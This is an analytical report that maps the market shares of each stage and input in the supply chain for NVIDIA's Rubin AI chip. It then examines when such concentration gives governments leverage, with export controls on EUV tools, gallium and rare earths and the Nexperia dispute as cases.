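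American companies sold $425 billion, or 53.4%, of the $795.6 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2025, according to LaRocca, who directs the SIA's market research. NVIDIA's revenue of $216 billion in the year to January 2026 was about half the American total. If the SIA counts all of that revenue (some is for networking gear and complete systems), removing NVIDIA from both totals would lower the American share to about 36%. NVIDIA's main competitors in AI chips, such as AMD and Broadcom, are also American, so the US share of AI chip design is probably well above 53.4%.

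A chip designer needs no fab, so entering design costs less than entering manufacturing, and Alphabet and Amazon have both done it. But a newcomer has to keep up with American chip companies, which spent $76.8 billion on research and development in 2025, or 18% of their sales. Customers would also have to adapt and retest years of software written for NVIDIA's chips to use another company's.

Three companies sell most of the design software for advanced chips: Synopsys and Cadence of the United States, and Siemens EDA. The best regional figures, which combine software with licensed designs, give the United States 68% and the EU 25%. Newer figures divide revenue by the buyers' region instead. Buyers in Asia outside Japan accounted for about 40% of the industry's $5.7 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and buyers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for 13%, according to SEMI's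 *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026).

Few companies can enter this market because the software has to model each process node exactly. The software's makers work with a foundry for years before the node opens to customers. A designer who relies on an unproven program may not find an error until the first wafers come back, after paying for a full set of photomasks.

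Arm is the largest seller of licensed designs, followed by Synopsys. NVIDIA's Vera, the general-purpose processor that works alongside Rubin, uses Arm's instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Arm owes its position largely to the programs others have already written for that instruction set. For smaller blocks, such as memory interfaces, customers prefer a design that has already worked in someone else's chip.

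### Wafers, photoresists and minerals

The leading wafer makers are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. The main suppliers of photoresists for advanced nodes are the Japanese firms JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm.

The free figures on these materials show who buys them. Chipmakers spent $73.2 billion on materials in 2025, including $45.8 billion for fabrication and $27.4 billion for packaging, according to SEMI (2026). Buyers in Taiwan accounted for 30% of the total, China for 21% and South Korea for 15%. These figures don't show how much Japan sells, so both rows name a leader but give no market share.

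Wafer plants are expensive, and wafers sell for little compared with the chips made on them, which discourages newcomers. Existing makers also know how to grow large crystals with almost no defects, a skill that takes years of trial and error. Photoresist needs less capital, but its makers keep their recipes secret and adjust them to each customer's process. A fab that changes its resist has to retest the whole process, and an error could ruin wafers worth far more than the savings from a cheaper resist. Approving a new supplier of materials or equipment generally takes three to four years, according to the SIA's October report.

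By the SIA's count, China dominates two minerals, tungsten and gallium. Tungsten matters more for Rubin, because fabs use it for tiny metal contacts inside the chip. Gallium goes mainly into other kinds of semiconductor, including some power and radio chips. The reasons for concentration differ from those in the other rows. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, so China's huge aluminium industry can extract it cheaply. Other countries could do the same, but low prices gave them little reason to until export restrictions recently changed that.

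### Leading-edge foundry work

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 and 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. These shares include old nodes, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips. Public figures are enough to estimate a rough minimum for its share of the advanced nodes alone.

In the third quarter of 2026, nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Wafers are most but not all of TSMC's business, so a cautious assumption for the second quarter is that two-thirds of its total revenue, or $26.8 billion, came from these nodes. Samsung's foundry had total sales of $3.26 billion that quarter and SMIC had $3.01 billion. Even if every dollar of both came from 7 nm and below, TSMC's share would be

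26.8 / (26.8 + 3.26 + 3.01) = 81%.

Excluding SMIC, which has no EUV machines for the 5 nm node and below, TSMC's share is 89%. Much of Samsung's foundry revenue comes from older nodes, so TSMC's share of the foundry work that AI chips need is probably above 90%. This supports the popular claim about TSMC better than the 2019 capacity figure does, but it counts revenue by where a firm is headquartered, so it doesn't show how much TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

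This stage costs the most to enter. TSMC's capital spending was $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times what Samsung's foundry earned in all of 2025. A foundry also needs experience, because it raises the share of working chips by finding and fixing faults over many wafers, and the one with the most customers gets the most practice. Learning a new process reduces margins even at TSMC, whose gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, mainly because it was starting to expand 2 nm production.

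Customers cannot easily switch foundries either. NVIDIA would have to redesign much of Rubin for another foundry's node and retest it. Cost is a further obstacle for governments that want such fabs at home. Building and running a fab in the United States has historically cost 30% to 50% more than in Asia, according to the SIA letter in Opportimes.

The fabs in turn depend on a few toolmakers, above all ASML. A new maker of EUV machines would have to match ASML's decades of development and its specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss.

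### HBM

Rubin uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, which three companies supply. NVIDIA's chief executive said in June 2026 that all three had qualified and were in production (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*). The same article puts the share of Micron, the only American supplier, in the mid-teens. SK Hynix and Samsung must have most of the rest, so companies headquartered in South Korea have about 85%, up from 79% in the second quarter of 2025.

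The leading company is less certain, but it is probably still SK Hynix. SK Hynix had 62% in that 2025 quarter and Samsung had 17%. Samsung has gained since, but if the two now have 85% together, it would need about 43% to take the lead.

Shares of all DRAM are a poor substitute, although they are newer and easier to find:

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | CXMT (China) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
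| Q3 2025 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 25.7% | – | TrendForce |
| Q1 2026 | 28.8% | 38.5% | 22.4% | – | TrendForce |
| Q2 2026 | 26% | 39% | 25% | 7% | Counterpoint |
| Q3 2026 | 29% | 38% | 21% | 9% | Counterpoint |

The figures come, in order, from ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025), 김, Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Combining TrendForce and Counterpoint data seems safe here because their estimates of SK Hynix's DRAM share for the second quarter of 2025 were close, at 38.7% and 39% respectively.

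SK Hynix lost the lead in DRAM largely because of prices. Ordinary DRAM became much more expensive in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, and SK Hynix depends on HBM more than its rivals do. It had also fixed many prices in long-term contracts. Its revenue more than tripled in a year, yet its share fell by 13 points. A map that used DRAM as a proxy for HBM would therefore have replaced SK Hynix with Samsung, even though the change had little to do with who can make HBM.

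Cost has not kept CXMT out of ordinary DRAM. The company is planning a second factory in Beijing that should bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. HBM has further barriers. A maker must stack a dozen or more thin dies with very few faults, because one bad die can spoil the stack, and then pass tests by AI chip designers. Counterpoint says CXMT's share of DRAM revenue may fall as Korean companies deliver more HBM4.

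The HBM row also depends on the foundry row. An HBM4 stack sits on a logic die that controls it, called the base die. Samsung makes this die in its own foundry, but SK Hynix has TSMC make its base dies. A stoppage at TSMC could therefore interrupt South Korean HBM production, a dependency that a table of market shares would not show.

### Advanced packaging and substrates

TSMC packages Rubin with its own CoWoS method, and OSATs such as ASE and Amkor do parts of similar work. China has 30% of all assembly, testing and packaging capacity and Taiwan has 28%, but these regional figures don't help here because most of that capacity handles much simpler chips.

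A packaging fault can ruin all of the expensive logic dies and HBM stacks in a Rubin package, so NVIDIA has good reason to stay with a supplier whose methods work. TSMC also makes the logic dies, so it can design the die and the package to fit each other, and it alone is responsible if they don't.

The package sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the machine. Ibiden and Shinko of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main makers. Most advanced substrates contain an insulating film from Ajinomoto, another Japanese company. Large substrates warp easily, so new makers have to learn to keep them flat through many layers, and customers test each design for a long time. SEMI reports that packaging materials revenue rose 9.3% in 2025, but part of the increase reflects the price of gold in bonding wire, so recent revenue growth is a weak guide to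 the market.

### The map

A dash in the table means the map has no dated share for that cell. The shares come from the original compilers or from articles that reported their figures.

| Stage or input | Leading firms | Headquarters share | Production share | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom | US 53.4% of all chip sales | Not applicable | 2025 | LaRocca | High for the leader, low for the AI share |
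| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | US 68%, EU 25%, with licensed designs | Not applicable | Probably 2022 | Evertiq | Medium |
| Licensed designs | Arm, Synopsys | Japan, through SoftBank; – | Not applicable | 2026 | Firm names | Low |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers | Japan; – | – | 2026 | Firm names | Low |
| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan; – | – | 2026 | Firm names | Low |
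| Tungsten | Chinese producers | – | China 85% | 2026 | SIA | Medium |
| Lithography tools | ASML | Netherlands 79%; EUV 100% | – | 2024 | CSET | High |
| Deposition and etching tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US 61% and 59% | – | 2024 | CSET | High |
| Leading-edge foundry work | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan over 80% of revenue, 7 nm and below | Taiwan 69% of capacity below 10 nm (2022) | Q2 2026 | Calculated from The Tribune and Market Business News | Medium |
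| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea about 85% | – | June 2026 | Calculated from 김 | Medium |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan; – | – | 2026 | NVIDIA, PolicyRisk | Medium for the leader |
| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron, Shinko | Japan or Taiwan; – | – | 2026 | Firm names | Low |

The weakest rows are materials, licensed designs and substrates. A few days of reading company accounts would improve the map most in these rows, since many of the firms are publicly listed and report sales by division.

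### Value added by region

The SIA and the Boston Consulting Group also divide the chain's value by activity and region. Evertiq reports part of this breakdown without giving the year or unit. The year is probably 2022, because Taiwan's 18% share of fabrication matches its share of fab capacity that year. Tung also lists a table of value added by activity and region for 2022.

| Region | Design | Software and licensed designs | Equipment | Materials | Fabrication | Assembly, testing and packaging |
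|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 68% | 47% | – | 10% | 3% |
| EU | 10% | 25% | 18% | – | 8% | 3% |
| Japan | – | – | 26% | 12% | 17% | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 18% | 17% | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 28% | 18% | 28% |
| China | 6% | 3% | – | – | 24% | 30% |

The materials column doesn't match the map. It gives Japan only 12%, although Japanese companies lead in wafers and photoresists. Its figures for Taiwan (28%) and South Korea (18%) are close to the shares of materials that buyers there purchased in 2025 (30% and 15%). The column therefore probably shows where chipmakers use materials, so Taiwan's 28% is not evidence that it controls their supply.

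The activities also differ widely in how much of the chain's value they add. By the 2021 estimate, design adds about half, software and licensed designs 4%, and assembly, testing and packaging 5%, which leaves about 41% for equipment, materials and fabrication. Multiplying the US share of each of the first three activities by its weight gives 0.51 × 50 + 0.68 × 4 + 0.03 × 5, or about 28% of the total. The other 41% would add 4 points if it were all fabrication and 19 if it were all equipment, so the US total is between 32% and 48%.

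On the map, Taiwan leads in both foundry work and advanced packaging, and Rubin needs both. Taiwan looks far less important by share of value. Even if fabrication accounted for the whole 41%, Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants together would add less than 9% of the chain's value. This is partly because the fabrication column counts wafers for every kind of chip, and a wafer of simple power switches counts as much as one of AI processors.

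Other value-added statistics use different boundaries. NCSES's *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency, covers the whole electronic component and circuit board industry, but it would miss American income from chips made in foreign fabs. That income is large. Many imported chips are designed in the United States and so can earn money for the country, according to Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026).

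### Little value, vital input

A country can add little value and still control an input because value added depends on the input's price, while control depends on what happens without it. If no input can replace another, the number of chips a producer can make is

Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ),

where x₁ is the available amount of the first input and a₁ is the amount each chip needs. The scarcest input sets the output, whatever it costs. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and needs $20 worth of photoresist. The resist is less than 0.1% of the price, but if supplies fall by half and the fab has no stocks, output falls by half too, and each missing $20 of resist costs $30,000 in sales.

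Competition between companies can keep an input cheap even where one country controls nearly all of it. The resist makers don't charge more because several of them compete for the same customers, who would also look for alternatives if prices rose sharply. But if the competitors all have their headquarters in one country, its government could restrict them all at once.

Design software is a real example. At the pace of early 2026, the industry earns about $23 billion a year, equal to 3% of what the world spent on chips in 2025. European toolmakers, including ASML, are another. If equipment makes up about a tenth of the chain's value, their 18% share of equipment is less than 2% of the whole chain's value.

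The formula overstates the damage in the short run, because companies hold inventory, and in the long run, because they find substitutes. It is most accurate for the months in between.

### Which rows change leader

The map's leaders depend most on whether one counts all chips or only those that AI needs. Three of the twelve rows get a different leading country when the market is wider:

| Row | Leader for AI chips | Leader for the wider market |
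|---|---|---|
| Foundry work | Taiwan, by revenue at 7 nm and below | China, with 24% of capacity for all chips |
| Packaging | Taiwan, for CoWoS | China, with 30% of all assembly, testing and packaging |
| Lithography tools | Netherlands | United States, with 47% of all chipmaking equipment |

The leader in foundry work changes partly because one measure uses revenue and the other uses capacity. By revenue, Taiwan leads with 78% of the foundry market, even when old nodes are included. China leads only by capacity, and only if the count also includes fabs that make chips for their owners. In packaging, China and Taiwan are 2 points apart, so a small revision could reverse their order.

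Changing how firms are assigned to countries affects fewer leaders. The lead in licensed designs moves from Japan to Britain if Arm is assigned to the country of its head office instead of its owner's. Counting by place of production almost certainly leaves Taiwan first in foundry work and South Korea first in HBM, because TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung make most of these products at home. It matters more for second place in HBM, which the United States holds through Micron, because Micron is building capacity abroad. 김 mentions a new fab in Taiwan that should deliver from mid-2027 and a packaging plant in Singapore that should add HBM capacity in the first half of 2027.

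Classifying equipment by where it is made, instead of by the maker's headquarters, could also change the equipment rows. Liang and Wang reported the SIA's comparison of headquarters and factories, but it combines equipment with materials, so it can't show whether the United States would lose its lead in deposition or etching tools.

In every row that has older figures, they show the same leading country. Taiwan led foundry revenue in 2024, South Korea led HBM in 2025, the United States led chip sales in 2024, and the Netherlands led lithography in 2019. The leading company changes only in the DRAM figures used as a substitute for HBM, from SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2025 to Samsung a year later. The rows without shares cannot be tested this way. Japan's lead in photoresists is probably secure because so many of the leading firms are Japanese, but either Japan or Taiwan could lead in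 substrates, depending on which products one counts.

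## When concentration gives a government leverage

Almost every row of the Rubin map has a leading country, but few of those countries could use their lead to put pressure on another. A concentrated input is a chokepoint only when five conditions hold:

1. Buyers need the input and have no workaround at a bearable cost.
2. They cannot replace it in time, whether by changing supplier, making it themselves or redesigning the product.
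3. They cannot live on stocks until then.
4. The governments with legal power over the suppliers act together, so that a buyer refused by one supplier cannot go to the next.
5. Retaliation costs those governments less than they gain.

The second and third conditions together determine how long a shortage lasts. If a replacement takes R months and stocks last S months, the shortage lasts R − S months, and there is no shortage if S is larger. The SIA's estimate of three to four years to approve a new supplier is one guide to R. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse their* cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, which found that American firms hit by tariffs took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia. Firms would probably move faster under a ban, because a tariff only makes the old supplier more expensive.

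For machines, S is the remaining working life of those already installed, which can be many years unless the ban also covers repairs and spare parts.

Public data can test some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | Useful data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Need | CSET's list of inputs, descriptions of the process | The cost of a workaround |
| Replacement | Market shares by company, patents | Whether a new product works in mass production |
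| Stocks | Unusually high imports, inventories in company accounts | Government reserves, stocks of single parts |
| Joint legal power | Headquarters, factory sites, origin of parts | Whether a government will use its power |
| Retaliation | Trade in the other direction, revenue from the target country | How much loss voters and allies will accept |

### Hubs and bargaining power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how governments use such positions. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks tend to form hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. They think the resulting imbalances last, whereas liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had argued that networks make countries depend on each other and that lopsided relationships tend to even out over time. A government that has legal authority over a hub,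 and domestic institutions that can use this authority, can gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon" effect) or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint" effect).

Their two test cases are the messaging network that banks use for transfers and the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies can both obtain information and cut other countries off, as long as they agree. On the internet, Washington doesn't need its allies' agreement to make companies hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to have other countries cut off.

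Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only as a likely further example, and their theory needs some adjustment for chips, because a machine keeps working after its maker stops selling. But both effects they describe, gaining information and gaining the power to refuse access, do occur with chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, gives Washington both by requiring foreign foundries to check who owns their customers.

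Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the advantage as a bargaining advantage. A government that bargains with an input hopes to resume sales once it gets what it wants, whereas the American and Dutch governments aim at denial and want China to have no EUV machines.

### How American law reaches foreign-made goods

American export controls can apply to a product made abroad in two ways, one of which depends on its American content. The controls normally cover the product if controlled American parts, software or technology account for more than 25% of its value. For some chipmaking tools bound for China, the threshold is zero, so one controlled part can be enough.

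The other is the foreign direct product rule, which covers specified goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. A Dutch lithography machine could fall under it as follows:

1. An American company sells an etching tool to a foundry in Taiwan.
2. The foundry uses the tool to make a simple controller chip, which counts as a product of American technology.
3. ASML installs the chip in a lithography machine in the Netherlands.
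4. Washington claims authority over the export of the whole machine because of the chip.

In its October 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that the rule can apply to any foreign-made chipmaking tool, because all of them contain chips made with American technology. The committee wants wider bans, so its reading of the law deserves some caution. But its factual claim about the chips is plausible. Given the American shares of etching and deposition tools, a fab outside China that used no American machines would be very unusual.

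The content test is harder to check from outside, because it requires a priced list of a machine's parts, which toolmakers don't publish. American exports to the Netherlands and Japan under customs code 8486, which includes parts, would give a rough idea of the total, though not of what goes into any one model. Annual reports can at least reveal crucial suppliers. In its report for 2024, which the committee quotes, ASML names the German company Zeiss as its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and says it would effectively have to stop business without them. Germany therefore has some power over EUV machines too, although a table of shares by company headquarters lists only the Netherlands.

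A government with legal power over foreign goods may choose not to use it. When Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and many other allied countries. It has been less reluctant to use its power over advanced chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign foundry or packaging company may need an American licence to deliver an advanced chip to the firm that designed it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers are among those who will have trouble unless Washington has already approved them.

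### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

Besides EUV, lithography machines can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to produce finer patterns. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Most other controls on tools and minerals are newer:

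| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced chipmaking tools and for supplies to China's advanced fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tool |
| August 2023 | China | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the best immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Wider tool controls, including some older immersion machines |
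| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | United States | More kinds of tool, about 140 more companies |
| December 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States |
| April 2025 | China | Licences for seven rare earths |
| September 2025 | United States | 50% Affiliates Rule |
| October 2025 | China | Wider rare-earth controls |
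| November 2025 | United States and China | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the mineral ban and the October rare-earth controls |
| November 2026 | United States and China | Extension of these suspensions into January 2027 |

In early December 2026, the American and Dutch licence requirements for tools were still in force, but the Affiliates Rule was suspended until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). China had also extended its pause on the newer rare-earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

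China has suspended its mineral ban until 27 January. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension covers only one clause of the 2024 announcement. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

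The next change may come from the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress. The Senate version would give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade its allies to adopt comparable controls, as Zhang reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. The bill covers immersion machines and would deny licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act.

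### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

EUV machines meet all five conditions better than any other input on the map. Fabs need them for efficient production at 5 nm and below, and only ASML sells them. China has no stock of them because the Dutch ban came before any delivery. Two friendly governments had the main legal power and agreed on how to use it. ASML had no existing EUV sales in China, so the ban cost it only future business. An analyst using the map would have predicted that Chinese fabs could not make the most advanced chips.

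The ban has held, and China has not found a replacement. In a 2015 roadmap, the Chinese government set targets of producing immersion machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged that China had not yet produced a commercially viable machine of either kind.

But Chinese fabs found a workaround. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV machines. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If that is right, SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. Each wafer also spends longer in the lithography machines, because DUV light needs several exposures to draw the finest patterns. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with these tools.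 The chokepoint has therefore made advanced chips expensive and scarce in China without stopping their production.

This workaround depends on machines that China bought while the rules still allowed it. By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more, so over half of them arrived after the Dutch began requiring export licenses for the best models. The House committee found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. Announcing controls in stages gave buyers time to build up S, and the MATCH Act's 240 days could give them time to do so again.

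### Etching and deposition tools

The United States had 59% of world sales of dry etching tools in 2024, and together with Japan it had 88%. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had 87% of sales of deposition tools. An analyst using a map of the supply chain would have predicted that a joint ban could hurt Chinese fabs badly for some years, while an American ban alone would lead many of them to buy from Tokyo Electron instead. The map would also have shown that Chinese toolmakers were already in both markets, but not in the market for EUV lithography tools.

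Joint action was largely missing. The House committee asked the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron) for their sales records and found that China spent $38 billion with them in 2024. That was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022, which implies that China spent about $23 billion in 2022, the year the main American controls began.

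These sales broke no law, as ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* notes. The committee attributes much of the problem to differences between the three countries' rules. Washington had barred American companies from supplying certain Chinese firms without a licence. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell to many of those firms, and their revenue from them rose as the American list grew. The committee also suspects that Lam moved some sales from restricted companies to newer ones not yet on the list.

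The total is probably reliable because it comes from the toolmakers, although their fiscal years differ. But it doesn't show that the controls failed, because it covers lithography, inspection and servicing as well as etching and deposition, and much of the equipment was for older chips, which the controls mostly didn't restrict. Fear of tighter rules may also have led Chinese fabs to buy early. The committee also reports that 45% of the Chinese revenue of four of the toolmakers from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that are now restricted, but some of these companies were unrestricted at the time of the sale.

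Allied governments hesitate to restrict exports because their equipment makers earn so much in China. China brought in 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025). Even without formal retaliation, a full ban would cost these companies more than a third of their sales at 2024 levels. ASML has less to lose now, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but up to $9 billion in sales is still at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

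Meanwhile, foreign tools have become easier to replace. Chinese toolmakers had 21% of their home market in the second quarter of 2025, 6 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to an estimate by Huatai Securities in the Caixin article. They progressed most in etching, deposition and cleaning. A joint ban in these fields would achieve less the longer the allies go without agreeing on one.

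### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China accounted for 99% of the world's primary, low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). By share alone, gallium is almost as concentrated as EUV machines. China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, Ruberry reports. The Survey lists China as the leading producer and exporter of germanium but gives no share. China's ban on mineral exports to the US also covered antimony, although China mined only 36% of the world's supply.

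A simple map would therefore have predicted that China had great leverage from gallium and rather little from antimony. The other conditions make its leverage from gallium weaker than its 99% share suggests, at least against makers of AI chips, who hardly use the metal. That share covers only crude gallium, and companies elsewhere refine and recycle gallium to the purity chipmakers require. Industry uses small quantities, so stocks are easy to keep. But new plants outside China would take years, and some American makers of power and radio chips could have run short before then.

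The leverage worked, although gallium may not have been the main reason. China imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to wider American chip controls. Almost eleven months later, Washington had not withdrawn those controls and had added the Affiliates Rule. In October 2025, China broadened its rare-earth controls. Within weeks, the two presidents reached a truce in South Korea, and both governments then suspended their newest measures. The Straits Times writes that China's export controls helped make Washington back down. The timing suggests that rare earths, which are used in motors, magnets and weapons as well as chipmaking tools, had more effect than gallium. However, tariffs were part of the same negotiations, so the effects are hard to separate.

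China's gain was also limited. In exchange for mineral exports, it got a pause in the new Affiliates Rule, but the older American tool controls stayed in place. The repeated two-month extensions help China maintain the threat, but each one also weakens it a little by giving American buyers time to build up stocks and find other suppliers.

### Nexperia's mature chips

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. Nothing in the market data would have made Nexperia stand out, because hundreds of fabs in many countries can make power chips and similar components. Someone using a map of the supply chain would have predicted that customers could buy elsewhere if Nexperia stopped delivering.

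In September 2025, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia. It cited serious governance problems and a threat to technological knowledge in Europe, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. The government wanted to keep Nexperia from moving operations to China, Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports. China responded by temporarily banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in the Chinese city of Dongguan, and carmakers soon ran short of them.

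The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit told Yicai Global that the Dongguan plant had handled about 70% of the company's shipments (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Suppose a carmaker had six weeks of stock and still received the other 30% of its usual deliveries. It would use up its stock at 70% of the normal rate, so it would run out after 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 weeks, which is normally less time than it takes to approve a different chip for a car.

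A map with a separate entry for each company at each stage could have revealed the problem if it included packaging plants and how much each handled. The OECD database does not, and the 70% figure became public after the shortage. Country shares for mature chips would not have helped, because the risk came from one company's plant and the time its customers needed to approve alternatives.

Nationality was also a poor guide to control. Nexperia was Chinese by ultimate parent and Dutch by head office. Dutch judges took away most of the voting rights of its Chinese parent, Wingtech, but Beijing could stop most of Nexperia's deliveries. Each government had legal power over one part of production, and the two parts depended on each other.

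The harm from retaliation outweighed the benefit of the intervention for the Dutch government, which suspended its order in November 2025. China also eased its export ban. But the court measures against Wingtech remain in force, according to EFE's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). Nexperia's Chinese unit began looking for other wafer sources in late 2025, and by September 2026 it reported that it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Replacement therefore took up to a year, which was too slow to help carmakers in 2025 but faster than the SIA's three to four years.

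Nexperia is still split. Wingtech says the managers appointed by the Dutch court proposed to leave it in charge of the Chinese business while outside investors took a majority of the rest. The managers deny planning to divide the company but are sounding out investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls the proposal an expropriation in Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

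### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Supporters of controls point to lithography, which Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET call "the critical chokepoint" because Chinese firms remain far behind in it despite gains in other tools. The House committee adds that controls cannot have started China's search for substitutes, because China's 2015 roadmap came years earlier. It estimates that China's state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, on top of about $73 billion in direct state funding from 2014 to 2021. In its view, China is already trying as hard as it can, so a wider ban would add little to the effort.

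Critics reply that a toolmaker needs more than money. It also needs customers who will install an unproven machine and help to improve it. Chinese fabs had little reason to take that risk while they could buy the best foreign tools, but a ban gives them one. According to Zhang, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would accelerate competing Chinese technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

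The Hindustan Times article describes two further drawbacks. Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead, and a ban on most DUV machines would tighten the supply of older chips everywhere. Some of the toolmakers weakened the first argument by telling the House committee that they could sustain their long-term growth without the Chinese market. To support the second, the article claims that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. That looks high compared with the OECD's figure of 37% for China's share of mature logic capacity, though its share at a single node could be well above its average. Even at 37%, a halt to Chinese expansion would affect carmakers and electronics firms around the world.

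Looking at each tool separately resolves much of this disagreement. China has no EUV product that extra orders could quickly improve, so the case for the ban is strong. Chinese firms already sell working etching and deposition machines, so they would get most of the sales that foreign firms lost. Older DUV machines are the hardest case. Chinese fabs still depend on ASML for new machines and repairs, but a servicing ban would give them a strong reason to open the machines up and learn to maintain them.

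It is harder to say how much of China's progress so far is due to controls. CSET credits both state funding and foreign restrictions. The most obvious test is whether Chinese toolmakers gained faster after October 2022. Two sources together give their share of equipment sales in China:

| Year | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2021 | 8% | Yole Group |
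| 2023 | 14% | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2025 | 23.2% | Yole Group |

The annual gain in share rose from 2 percentage points to 3 and then 4.6, but the growth rate hardly changed. The share grew by about 33% in the first year, 32% a year in the next two and 29% a year in the last two. New companies often grow by a fairly steady percentage while they are small, so these figures don't establish that the controls made a difference. The sources may also define the market differently, and the period before the controls isn't a clean baseline, because Washington had already put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in 2020.

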